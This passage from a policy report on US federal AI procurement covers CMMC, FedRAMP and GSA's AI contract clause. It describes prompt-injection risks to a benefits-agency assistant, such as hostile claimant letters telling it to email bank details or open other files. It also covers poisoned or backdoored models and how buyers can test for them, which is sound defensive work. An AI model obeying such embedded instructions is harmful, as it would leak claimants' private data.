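The form also fell short for AI buyers because it covered only how a vendor develops software. A vendor could follow every practice on it and still sell an assistant that obeys instructions in a claimant's letter. The benefits agency loses a convenient starting point with the form's withdrawal, but it would have had to write its own questions about the model anyway.

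### The Pentagon's long road to outside audits

The evidence on self-assessment is better in defence. Since 2016, the federal government has required companies that hold non-public contract information to meet 15 security requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Pentagon requires companies to meet 110 if they hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified. At first it accepted contractors' own word that they complied.

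In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general audited nine contractors and, Schoemaker reports, found that they were missing many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. Nine companies are too few to estimate a failure rate for an industry of about 200,000, but they show that a contractor's signature does not guarantee compliance. The audit also found that department officials had sent out documents without the markings that tell a contractor how to handle them, and had not verified the security of contractors' networks.

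The Pentagon responded by assigning a confidence level to each type of check. A contractor's self-assessment gave "low" confidence, a review of the security plan with an interview gave "medium", and an on-site inspection gave "high". On-site inspections of 117 suppliers, summarised in December 2022, found hundreds of unmet requirements. Each supplier had 110 requirements to meet, or 12,870 across the group, so if "hundreds" meant 500 failures in total, the suppliers had met about 96% of them. Still, an intruder may need only one gap. The sample was also not random, because the department reserved on-site inspections for critical programmes.

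The starkest figures come from a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, in which 70% claimed compliance on the basis of a self-assessment but only 13% met the minimum requirements. The survey is a weaker source, and its exact percentages deserve little weight. CyberSheath, which commissioned it, sells compliance services to defence contractors and benefits when they worry about compliance. Both figures also depend on what suppliers said about themselves, and the gap between them depends on where CyberSheath set the minimum. Still, the finding that suppliers overstate their compliance is consistent with what government inspectors found on real networks.

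Congress told the Pentagon to build a consistent cybersecurity framework for its suppliers, and in 2020 the Pentagon launched the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The early version would have required most suppliers to pass an outside assessment before winning work. Small businesses, which make up about three quarters of the industry, objected to the cost and complexity. The Pentagon then cut the number of suppliers needing more than a self-assessment from 221,286 to 78,085. It finalised the revised programme in October 2024 and started a three-year phase-in on 10 November 2025.

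| Level | What the contractor holds | Requirements | Who would check, under the full plan | What applies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year | The same |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An outside assessor every three years if the information is defence-related; otherwise the contractor | The contractor, every three years |
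| 3 | The same, for critical programmes | 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years | No Level 3 assessment |

Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. A Level 2 contractor can pass with some gaps if it closes them within 180 days, but Level 1 allows none.

The last column differs from the plan because the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026. That phase would have brought in outside assessors from 10 November. For now, the department relies on self-assessments and a few of its own inspections. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) told contractors to expect amendments removing outside certification from contracts that already required it.

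One reason was a shortage of assessors. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* reports that officials contrasted the 100,000 or more contractors that would eventually need an assessment with the limited number of firms able to do one. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, had put the number of assessors at around 100 in May and quoted experts who wanted thousands. To assess 100,000 companies every three years, each assessor would have to finish nearly one assessment every day of the year. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for such a shortage. Officials replied that they could issue waivers, but GAO thought that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

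Cost was the other reason. Using the Pentagon's 2023 draft rule, Schoemaker puts the annual cost at about $14,300 for a company that assesses itself and about $37,000 for one that needs outside assessment and certification. The $22,700 difference comes to about $1.8 billion a year across some 80,000 companies, and none of that pays for security controls. These figures are averages, and GAO cites estimates from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that, at a July event with officials, the head of a small manufacturer described choosing each year between another machine, another engineer and CMMC compliance.

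If an outside assessment lowers the yearly chance of a serious breach by one percentage point, it is worth paying the extra $22,700 when a breach would do at least $2.27 million of damage. The one point is a guess, and better evidence could change it substantially. But the theft of a million claimants' medical details would easily do more than $2.27 million of damage, while a leak of parking permits might not, which supports Schoemaker's advice to audit according to risk.

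The suspension has not settled the argument. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that more than half backed the pause. The responses came from contractors affected by the programme, so even wider support would not have been surprising. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small businesses in government, points out that the request had asked for ideas on "optimizing self-attestation capabilities". In October the Pentagon's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In December a Florida assessment firm sued, arguing that the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking, according to DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues (2026) in *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on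 CMMC audit requirements*.

The prospect of an audit may make contractors assess themselves more carefully. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the 302 contractors in CyberSheath's 2026 survey gave themselves an average score of 51 out of 110, up from 33 a year earlier. (Contractors lose points for missing controls, and the average was negative until 2025.) Yet only 65% were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, compared with 89% the year before. The survey took place in May 2026, two months before the suspension, when contractors still expected outside assessors in November. They may have begun to look at their own scores as an assessor would. If so, the threat of an audit was improving self-assessment before any audit took place, and the suspension has weakened that threat. The Pentagon says it can still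 inspect any contractor at any time, but it has not said how often it will.

The benefits agency would learn little about an AI product from a perfect CMMC score. The 110 requirements cover how a company protects information on its own networks, and NIST wrote them before AI agents were in common use, but Congress has told the Pentagon to extend CMMC to AI. GAO notes that the contract clauses behind the requirements do not apply to purchases made up solely of off-the-shelf commercial products, so a vendor selling the same assistant to everyone might be exempt.

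### What a FedRAMP authorization covers

FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, needs far fewer assessments because it examines a product once and lets agencies share the result. The vendor pays an accredited assessor to check the service against the SP 800-53 controls for its impact level. The assessor sends a report to the vendor and the government, and a government official decides whether to authorise the service. An agency that wants to use the service can start from the existing evidence, but its own official must still decide whether to let the service handle the agency's data.

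The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Under the older route, a vendor normally needed an agency to sponsor it and had to describe its controls in long documents. The new route drops the sponsorship requirement and replaces much of the writing with automated evidence on a shorter list of "key security indicators". In principle, an agency can then see whether a control works this week instead of relying on the last assessment. GSA began with low-impact services and then piloted moderate-impact ones. In August 2025 it prioritized AI assistants meant for routine use by federal staff.

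Several AI services had authorizations by then, including three at the high impact level: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, Google's Gemini in its Workspace office software, and Amazon Bedrock, through which agencies can use models from Anthropic and Meta.

Authorization of the hosting is good evidence about the servers, accounts, encryption and logs, so an agency can rely on it for several controls in its baseline, such as those that protect stored prompts and model weights. It is very weak evidence about the model. Two vendors could run assistants on the same authorized cloud, one with tight limits on its tools and one that can email anybody, and the cloud's authorization would not help the agency tell them apart. Assessors check that a stranger cannot break into the server, but the benefits agency also has to worry that a stranger could manipulate the assistant through a letter a caseworker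 asks it to read.

The agency should also find out what the authorization includes. A vendor may truthfully advertise that its product runs on an authorized cloud even though no assessor has examined the product. Or the assistant may be inside the authorized boundary while its web search sends each query to a company outside it. The agency can ask for a diagram of the boundary and trace on it the path of one case file, from upload to deletion.

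### What documents can show

One useful document is the AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and software in a system. In May 2026 the G7 (2026) cyber agencies, working with the European Commission, published minimum elements for such lists. The guidance is voluntary but may help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). It supplements the lists that buyers already request for ordinary software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), released in July with many foreign partners, updates the elements for software in general for the first time since 2021. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, advises buyers to start with these general elements and says that AI systems may need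 more.

A vendor's component list is most useful when somebody finds a flaw in a common component. An agency that keeps these lists can search them and know within minutes which of its systems contain the component. Without them, it has to write to every vendor and wait for replies. The list can also change a decision before award. If it shows that a vendor built an assistant it calls proprietary on a model anyone can download, the agency should ask what the vendor has added to protect it, because attackers can practise on their own copy of the model.

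A parts list doesn't show whether the parts are sound or whether the vendor has connected them safely. A poisoned dataset and a clean one can have identical entries. The vendor also writes the list, and if the vendor hosts the system, the agency cannot scan the servers for parts the list omits. In that case the list is a detailed self-attestation. The agency could have an outside assessor compare the list with the running system as part of the assessment it asks for.

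AI developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what weaknesses they found. Good cards include unfavourable results that a buyer can plan around, such as Anthropic's 1% figure for attacks in a web browser. But a system card describes the developer's model in the developer's own set-up. If the benefits agency buys from a reseller that has added its own instructions, a search tool and an email connection, the card covers only one part of the product, and perhaps not the part most likely to fail.

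The agency therefore needs a test report on the product as it will run, with the same versions and the same tools switched on. It should also ask to see the attacks that succeeded. Given the results of the large 2025 contest, a report with no successful attacks probably means the attackers were weak. A vendor may reasonably hesitate to share working attacks, since a leak would help criminals, but the agency can read them under a confidentiality agreement or at the vendor's office.

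### Testing by the government

Most agencies cannot afford a specialist team to attack each product they consider. In March 2026 GSA, which negotiates many purchases for the rest of the government, and NIST started a partnership to evaluate AI systems. Agencies have a strong reason to pool this work. If forty of them want the same model, one skilled team can attack it for a month and share the results, instead of each contracting office managing only a short demonstration.

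A central team can test the model, but not the benefits agency's files, permissions and mail server. The containment controls in the last section depend on these, so the agency has to test them itself. Much of this is fairly easy. Staff can create fictional claimants, plant instructions in some of their letters, log in as different caseworkers and record what the assistant opens and sends.

Even if staff try *n* hostile letters and none works, others like them may still succeed. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So after 100 attacks with no successes, the agency can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. Getting that bound below 1% takes about 300. These bounds apply only to the kind of letter that staff thought to write, and don't cover an attacker who studies the assistant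 and adapts.

Permissions need fewer tests than the model's behaviour because the same code handles every request. If the file system blocks one caseworker's request for another's case, it will very likely block the next such request, as long as the settings are the same for all users. A few dozen attempts across different roles and file types may be enough. The agency can then spend most of its effort on the model's behaviour, where each attempt provides less evidence.

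Vendors can also prepare for the test. A vendor that has seen the agency's hostile letters can adjust its filters to catch those letters and few others, so the agency should keep them secret and write new ones for each competition. The agency should also test through an ordinary customer account where it can, because a demonstration system that the vendor's best engineers set up for the test may be safer than the one the agency receives after award.

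Staff skills limit how well a buyer can carry out these checks. The Pentagon's training university introduced an online course on CMMC in February 2025, and 267 people had completed it by that September, according to GAO. A course for senior staff, which opened in July, had 18 graduates. Both courses were voluntary and new, so the numbers have probably grown since. But testing an AI agent by attacking it takes much rarer skills than checking the familiar controls on CMMC's list.

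### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Some checks need access that no buyer will get, such as the company's internal test results or models it has not released. A few AI companies have let outside evaluators do some of these checks. METR and Apollo Research have tested some companies' models before release, and METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. These evaluators need the company's consent, so a buyer who relies on their work should ask what they were allowed to see and whether the company could edit their report.

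In 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to let outside experts test their systems before release. Schoemaker points out that the government had no way to enforce these commitments. An agency that wants outside testing therefore has to require it in the contract.

Outside assessors can find things that a company's own documents miss. But the company may have good reason to keep some of what the assessors saw out of the published report, for example because it would help attackers. A procurement officer then gets the assessors' conclusion without much of the evidence for it, and the conclusion's value depends on the assessors' reputation.

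These assessors mostly study the danger from a company's most capable models, and none has looked at the benefits agency's assistant. Their work could help the agency judge whether a developer tells the truth about its models, and so how far to trust the system card, but it cannot replace an assessment of the product.

### Why results go stale

The benefits agency may test an assistant in March, sign in June and receive a different model in July under the same product name. Developers retrain and replace models, and vendors rewrite the standing instructions sent to the model with each request, adjust the filters and add tools. Any of these changes can invalidate a good test result, even if the change was meant as an improvement. For example, if the vendor gives the assistant a longer memory so that it handles complicated cases better, instructions from one claimant's letter may still be in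 memory when it opens the next file.

The result can also become outdated even if the product hasn't changed, because attackers learn, as happened with the 12 published defences. A three-year cycle like CMMC's makes some sense for locks, accounts and backups, but very little for a model's resistance to hostile text. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has said CMMC should rely less on point-in-time checks.

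Automated evidence of the kind FedRAMP now favours can show that encryption is still on and that an old account has been removed. Somebody still has to rerun the attacks on a new model, because this evidence cannot show how the model will handle a letter it has not processed before.

Retesting need not be expensive if the agency plans for it before award. The agency can save its hostile letters as a script, run them on the version it is about to buy, and record the results with the version number and settings. When the vendor gives notice of a change, the agency runs the script again and compares the results. If the old version followed the instructions in 2 of 300 letters and the new one follows them in 15, the agency can block the assistant's access to email until the vendor explains why. The script will miss new kinds of attack, so specialists still need to add to it, perhaps twice a year.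 The solicitation must reserve the agency's right to run these tests and to keep the old version running while it tests the new one. Many vendors retire old models on their own schedule, so an agency without that right may have to use an untested assistant or go without one.

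## What does the US federal government require of AI vendors?

An agency can find out about an update to an AI assistant, or retest the assistant afterward, only if its contract gives it the right. As of December 2026, the most detailed federal contract terms for AI are in GSA's clause 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October. Most other federal documents on AI security either bind agencies rather than vendors or are nonbinding.

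| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's memo on buying AI, M-25-22 | In force | Agencies, except for national security systems |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | In force as a class deviation | Vendors whose contracts contain it |
| Sections 1512, 1513 and 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 | Law | The Pentagon, which can pass duties on to vendors |
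| NIST's control overlays and Cyber AI Profile | In development | Nobody yet |
| The 2026 guidance on AI agents from CISA and its partners | Published, voluntary | Nobody |

A class deviation authorises an agency to depart from the acquisition rules for a whole class of contracts before going through formal rulemaking.

### OMB's instructions to agencies

OMB's April 2025 memo, M-25-22, binds a vendor only where an agency has copied its terms into a contract. OMB wanted contracts to ban training commercial AI with non-public government data, provide for continued testing and monitoring, and require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. The memo lists no security controls and leaves system security mostly to older federal rules, such as the authorization requirement. Those rules barely cover hidden instructions or agents with email accounts.

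Such instructions produce uneven contracts. The benefits agency might require notice of every model change while another agency accepts a vague promise of cooperation, and a vendor selling to both has to negotiate twice. GSA can reduce this problem because other agencies order through contracts it has already negotiated, including the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of commercial products and services.

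### The March draft

GSA released the first version of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March as part of a routine update, or "refresh", of the schedule contracts, and gave companies two weeks to comment. On 19 March it removed the clause from that update and extended the deadline to 3 April, as the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reports. GSA (2026) told companies it would consider their comments but not formally respond to them.

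The draft covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term it did not define. Its most detailed terms were about data. The government would own whatever it put into the system and whatever the system produced. The vendor could use this data only to perform and support the contract, unless the contracting officer authorised another use in writing. When the contract ended, the vendor would have to delete the data, including backups, and certify in writing that it had done so.

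The vendor also had to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data. Both could be stored on the same servers, as long as access controls, labels or encryption prevented customers from accessing each other's records. For the benefits agency, this would reduce the risk that another customer's search brings up a claimant's medical file.

GSA called its limits on human access "eyes off" handling. The vendor's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. The vendor had to log and justify each access and let the government see the log. An assessor can check most of these requirements, which makes "eyes off" handling a full control.

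If a system retrieved documents, reasoned in steps or used tools, the vendor had to make available a summary of the steps, with links to the sources and relevant excerpts. GSA listed this requirement under human oversight, but it would also help against attacks that permissions cannot stop. For example, if the assistant reported that a claimant met every condition, the caseworker could see that the only source was a sentence in the claimant's own letter.

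The disclosure terms were weaker. The vendor had to list the AI systems it used and state whether it had modified them to comply with foreign or commercial rules. Unless the contracting officer asked sooner, this was due within 30 days after award, when the agency had already chosen the vendor. On request, the vendor also had to hand over "existing commercial documentation" sufficient to show compliance. A vendor that had never tested its product against hidden instructions could meet this requirement without running such a test.

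Under the draft, a vendor had seven calendar days to report a change that materially weakened safety guardrails, increased bias or made outputs less truthful. The period started when the vendor identified the effect, so a vendor that monitored its product poorly could take longer to report it. If an update went out on 1 July and the vendor noticed the problem on the 20th, it could wait until the 27th to tell the benefits agency, which would have used a weaker assistant for nearly four weeks. The draft partly made up for this by requiring 30 days' written notice before a vendor materially changed the AI systems it had disclosed or brought in a new company to provide or run the AI. Vendors also had to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a new model before the old one was withdrawn, for 30 days if it was a major version and 15 if it was a minor one.

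GSA also reserved the government's right to run automated tests on the deployed system at any time, without showing the vendor their contents. The benefits agency could use this right to rerun its script of hostile letters. But GSA named bias, truthfulness, safety and unsolicited ideological content as test subjects, and left security to "other factors determined by the Government". Because the right is to "automated" tests, it is also doubtful that an agency could use human attackers who adapt as they go, the kind who broke most of the published defences.

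Under the draft's last paragraph, the parties to an order could agree to revise the terms on privacy, change notices and data handling, including the separation of the agency's data. They could not revise the terms on incident reporting, testing, American origin or political neutrality, including the rule against "ideological dogmas".

#### The ban on refusals

GSA included one term in the draft for reasons that had little to do with security, but it could affect security. Under this term, the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the vendor's discretionary policies, and the government would get a licence to use it for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft followed a dispute between the government and Anthropic about whether a vendor may limit lawful uses of its models, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls a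 "very public breakup".

The case for the term is that elected governments, not companies, should decide what agencies may lawfully do. The civil-liberties objection is that the law often lags behind technology, so a vendor's refusal to help with, say, bulk analysis of citizens' messages may be the only limit until a court or legislature acts.

The draft contained no exception for security measures, though one sentence could have added one. Suppose the benefits assistant declines to email ten people's bank details because the request looks like a hidden instruction. It has refused to produce an output because of a filter the vendor chose to install. A sensible contracting officer would not call that a breach, but the draft's wording could allow it.

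### What GSA changed in June

GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) put a revised clause out for comment on 17 June. GSA had not yet decided whether to issue it as a deviation, begin formal rulemaking or do both.

The revision covered only large language models that processed government data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to what the agency was buying. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) attributes the changes to substantial industry pushback over the breadth of the March text. GSA also limited the government's licence to the purposes of the contract but kept the ban on refusals.

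Vendors gained an express right to withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. This weakens a buyer's security less than it may seem to, because the benefits agency has little use for the weights, and keeping a copy on its own servers would give attackers another place to steal them from. The agency needs test results, which the exemption does not list, although a vendor might try to claim that they are trade secrets.

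GSA made some safeguards stricter. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes how the agency replaced the general "eyes off" rule with specific technical controls. Vendors had to process data automatically, without human review of the content, and encrypt it so that staff could not read it. They also had to maintain the system without exposing the data and keep audit logs that tracked processing without recording the data itself.

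Logs without content are safer if they leak, but less useful for investigating an attack. An investigator could see that the assistant tried to open ten files at 14:03, but could not read the letter containing the instruction to do so. The agency could keep its own full record of prompts and outputs, under its own access rules. It would have to arrange that before the contract starts, because content that was never stored cannot be recovered.

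GSA also required 30 days' notice for more kinds of planned change, such as changes to the controls that protect data. Vendors had to report emergency changes immediately, then describe how they could reverse them. The seven-day notice still applied to effects that the vendor discovered later. Letson and colleagues point out that model updates often shift performance in subtle ways, so vendors would need monitoring good enough to detect these shifts.

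#### Four roles, and who can keep the promises

A prime contractor is the company that signs with the government, and flow-down is its duty to put the same terms in its subcontracts. The March draft simply made the prime contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI. In June GSA wrote four separate flow-down clauses for four roles:

- the developer, which trains the model or makes it available;
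- the operator, which hosts and runs it;
- the integrator, which adapts it to a particular use, for example by writing its standing instructions;
- the service provider, which delivers the finished product to government users.

The benefits assistant might involve all four if a small firm sells an application that another company built on a third company's model and that runs on a fourth company's cloud. Alternatively, the prime contractor could collect signed attestations from its suppliers. That is cheaper than renegotiating every contract, but the agency would again be relying on self-attestation, this time by suppliers and passed on by the contractor.

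Trade groups argued that many vendors could not keep the promises GSA wanted. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) points out that most of these vendors integrate or use another company's model. They cannot stop the developer's staff from reviewing content. They also may not be able to find out whether the developer has configured the model to comply with foreign law, which the June text required them to certify within 30 days of award. Because the clause overrode commercial terms of service, a vendor could be liable for something that only its supplier controlled. The Coalition asked for protection from liability where a model provider refused to cooperate, and for a duty of "commercially reasonable efforts" instead of a guarantee.

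The factual point is good, but the proposed protection would leave the agency with nobody to hold responsible, because the developer never signed the contract and the vendor that did would have an excuse. It would be better for the vendor to disclose, before award, which terms its model provider has refused. The agency could then accept the gap, add its own safeguard or buy from someone else.

The Coalition also wanted "processed by" a model to mean only data submitted directly to the model, excluding the software that handles that data before and after. This would be a mistake for security. Attackers can often copy case files from the search index or document store more easily than they can extract them from the model, and the most dependable controls are in the software around the model.

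PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers may have no contract with the people who download their models in which to include the terms, and they never see the agency's data. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia commented that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Palantir and Microsoft were among the other companies with major objections, which included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

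### The clause in force since October

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the clause as a class deviation at the end of September. Contracting officers could use it immediately, before the official date of 19 October, and could choose to add it to existing contracts. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, which would involve another round of public comment. GSA planned to add it to the schedule contracts on 6 November, in Refresh 34, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

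| Subject | March draft | June revision | October deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for any "AI capabilities" | Language models that process government data, with two exemptions | Language-model products the government buys, where the model is a material feature |
| Human access to data | Only when strictly necessary, with a log | Technical controls that stop staff seeing content | Hosting, support, security and maintenance firms have access only as far as the contract needs |
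| Suppliers | Prime contractor answers for all of them | Four flow-down clauses, by role | Flow-down to subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | "Maximize" use of models under US control | Exceptions for fully open models and open components |
| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" | The same, with new detail | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
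| Weakened safeguards | Notice within seven days | The same | The same |
| Government tests | Automated, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same | Automated |

The final scope is wider than June's in that it expressly includes chatbots, agents and document or productivity tools built on a language model. A caseworker who pastes a medical report into a word processor's AI assistant exposes it just as one using a dedicated system does. The scope is also narrower, because the clause no longer applies when a vendor uses AI only on its internal systems, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A consultancy studying the agency's claims backlog might therefore run case files through its own chatbot without the clause applying. Other confidentiality terms may cover that, but the agency should check that they do and ask consultants which AI they use.

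GSA dropped the four roles and largely adopted Nvidia's principle. According to Wiley, the requirements now flow down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, and only firms that process, transmit or handle government data count as subcontractors. The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them. It can show compliance through flow-down terms, attestations and records of its checks, and it must notify the contracting officer of material violations.

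A less noticed addition may help agencies more. It requires the vendor to supply the guidance, documentation and technical capability needed to configure the model where compliance depends on its configuration. If the benefits agency wanted to limit the assistant to the permissions of the caseworker using it, but the product had no such setting, the agency could cite this requirement.

The deviation also protects what GSA calls "Government Usage Context", meaning records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal, individually or together, how the government works. For example, hourly counts of queries about one clinic contain no medical details, but the clinic's owner could infer from them that the agency had opened a fraud investigation. The test resembles one that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, proposed at GSA's listening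 session in July. It improves on the earlier drafts, which dealt with ownership of logs but did not define such patterns.

The final text mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", although the government can still test for ideological content. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that some of the earlier commenters were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice. Companies also have to identify the changes themselves. In the July version of *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that carries its deviations, GSA said it did not expect to post marked-up text and suggested that readers use AI tools to compare the versions.

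### How much of this is a security baseline?

The title of GSA's clause resembles that of an older federal clause on the "basic safeguarding" of contractors' information systems, which is the source of the 15 requirements at the lowest level of CMMC. Those requirements are controls that can be checked one by one, such as limiting system access to authorised users. GSA's clause instead mostly covers who owns the data, what the vendor may do with it and who has to be told when things change.

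Encryption, separation of customers, restricted human access and deletion each appeared in at least one draft. These duties protect prompts and outputs against a careless or dishonest vendor, but do much less against an outsider who manipulates the model. The March draft does not mention prompt injection or data poisoning. It required "reasonable" safeguards against unauthorised access, but no limits on an agent's tools, no test against adaptive attackers and no way to confirm that the running model is the one the vendor released. The later changes dealt mainly with scope, ownership, suppliers and notices.

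The result is a good data-rights clause with some data-security controls. An agency that treats it as a full baseline will have strong rights over its case files but too little protection against an attacker copying them. For the benefits assistant, the agency still has to write its own terms on permissions, approved email addresses, short-lived keys and attack testing.

Strong data rights can hinder security. Suppose a claimant's letter contains a new trick that gets past the vendor's filter. The letter is government data, and the drafts barred vendors from using such data to improve any AI model. Under a strict reading, the vendor could not use the letter to train a better filter, and its other customers would remain exposed. The Coalition had asked GSA to let vendors keep security logs and telemetry. The October text excludes "technical system-level generated information" from the outputs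 that the government owns, which probably exempts many logs but not the letter. An agency can solve this by consenting in advance to vendors using attack samples for defence once the claimant's details are removed.

### What Congress asked of the Pentagon

Congress addressed the missing part, protection of the AI system itself, in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The GSA clause can also apply to the military, because the March draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA. But the clause does not address the Pentagon's particular concern that a foreign intelligence service might steal or sabotage a model.

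Section 1512 required the Pentagon to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, prompt injection, data leakage and the extraction of models through repeated queries. It would affect vendors only indirectly, through what programme offices then ask of them.

Section 1513 is the provision aimed at vendors. It requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, and the framework must address four areas of risk:

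1. **Workforce.** An engineer with access to model weights might copy them for a foreign government or a competitor.
2. **Supply chain.** A vendor might train on poisoned data or install counterfeit hardware.
3. **Tampering.** An adversary might alter a model so that it fails in particular circumstances, for instance by ignoring one type of vehicle in drone footage.
4. **Theft or accidental exposure.** An intruder might take the model, or a vendor might leave it on an unprotected server.

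The coverage extends beyond case files and prompts to the vendor's staff, buildings and development process. Congress also wanted protection to increase with the harm that theft or tampering could cause, so that the most capable systems get the strongest security. The tiers in this baseline depend on the model as well as the data. A model that could help plan cyberattacks would need strong protection even if the Pentagon had never given it a secret document.

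The plan is to build on existing standards, including NIST's, and to attach the framework to CMMC and the defence acquisition rules, which contractors already know. But the department suspended outside CMMC assessments in July, a month after section 1513's deadline for a progress report to Congress. An AI framework attached to CMMC now would rely on companies to assess themselves against requirements harder than the 110 they already struggle to meet.

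A 2026 class deviation, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, requires Pentagon contracting officers to follow revised text on information security and supply chain security instead of the codified rules. It also revises Part 240 of the defence supplement, which would be a natural place for AI requirements. Section 1513 assigns work to the department, but it places no duty on vendors until the department writes the framework into those rules or into individual contracts.

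Section 1533 called for a department-wide team by June 2026 to oversee AI models, and a common framework a year later for assessing their performance, security and other qualities. If the framework works, a military service would not have to start over on a model that another service has already assessed. Congress set an earlier deadline for the security framework than for the assessment framework, so vendors may have to comply for a while before anyone has settled how to measure compliance.

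### When origin is a fair stand-in for security

GSA's March draft banned AI components that any non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Taken literally, the ban would have excluded a US model that used a software library by a Canadian programmer. In June GSA asked vendors to maximise their use of models that US companies develop, manage and operate, and allowed incidental foreign components if they introduced no security risk or foreign control. In section 1532 of the defence act, Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to remove AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems.

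Origin is a good indicator of security when a foreign company *runs* the model. The agency's prompts then travel to that company's servers, and the company's government may be able to compel it to hand them over. No test of the model would reveal this risk, because it comes from the laws the company is subject to. An agency is right to ask where the company is and who can give it orders.

The indicator is much weaker for a model that the agency downloads and runs on its own servers without an outside connection, because the developer never receives the prompts. The developer might still have trained the model to behave badly in response to some trigger, and current methods cannot reliably rule that out. GSA evidently had this risk in mind when it asked commenters about changes to a model that could "covertly affect" data or decisions. But poisoned web pages can cause the same behavior in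 an American model, and the containment controls that limit the damage work regardless of who trained the model.

The October deviation distinguishes "fully open" models, whose architecture, parameters, code and training data are all available for inspection, from "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the parameters but not the training code and data. Prime contractors need not pass down the foreign-control terms for fully open models or open-source components, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. The distinction has some logic, since experts can examine more of a model when more of it is published. But publication doesn't guarantee inspection. Nobody reads through billions of training documents, so a few hundred poisoned ones would be easy to miss.

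On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed stricter rules in a report. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the report recommends barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warns that removing them later would take years. The warning is reasonable, because an agency that builds its processes around one model will find it expensive to switch. The report's examples include the US maker of the coding tool Cursor, which shows that rules based on where a vendor is incorporated can miss Chinese models in American products. The buyer has to see the AI bill of materials to know which model a product uses.

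NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were, on average, 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. That supports avoiding those models for an assistant that reads strangers' letters. But testing revealed the weakness, and a US model with the same score would be just as dangerous. The models have also changed since then. Country of origin is a reasonable basis for deciding who may host government data and for giving a model's training extra scrutiny. For resistance to hidden instructions, the benefits agency should test with its own hostile letters and require the same minimum score from every model.

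## What do other governments require?

The vendor of the benefits assistant will probably also want to sell it to welfare agencies abroad and in US states. Most of the security requirements the vendor would face there apply to the company itself or its cloud hosting. The European Union comes closest to regulating the assistant itself, but it has postponed those rules until December 2027.

### The United Kingdom

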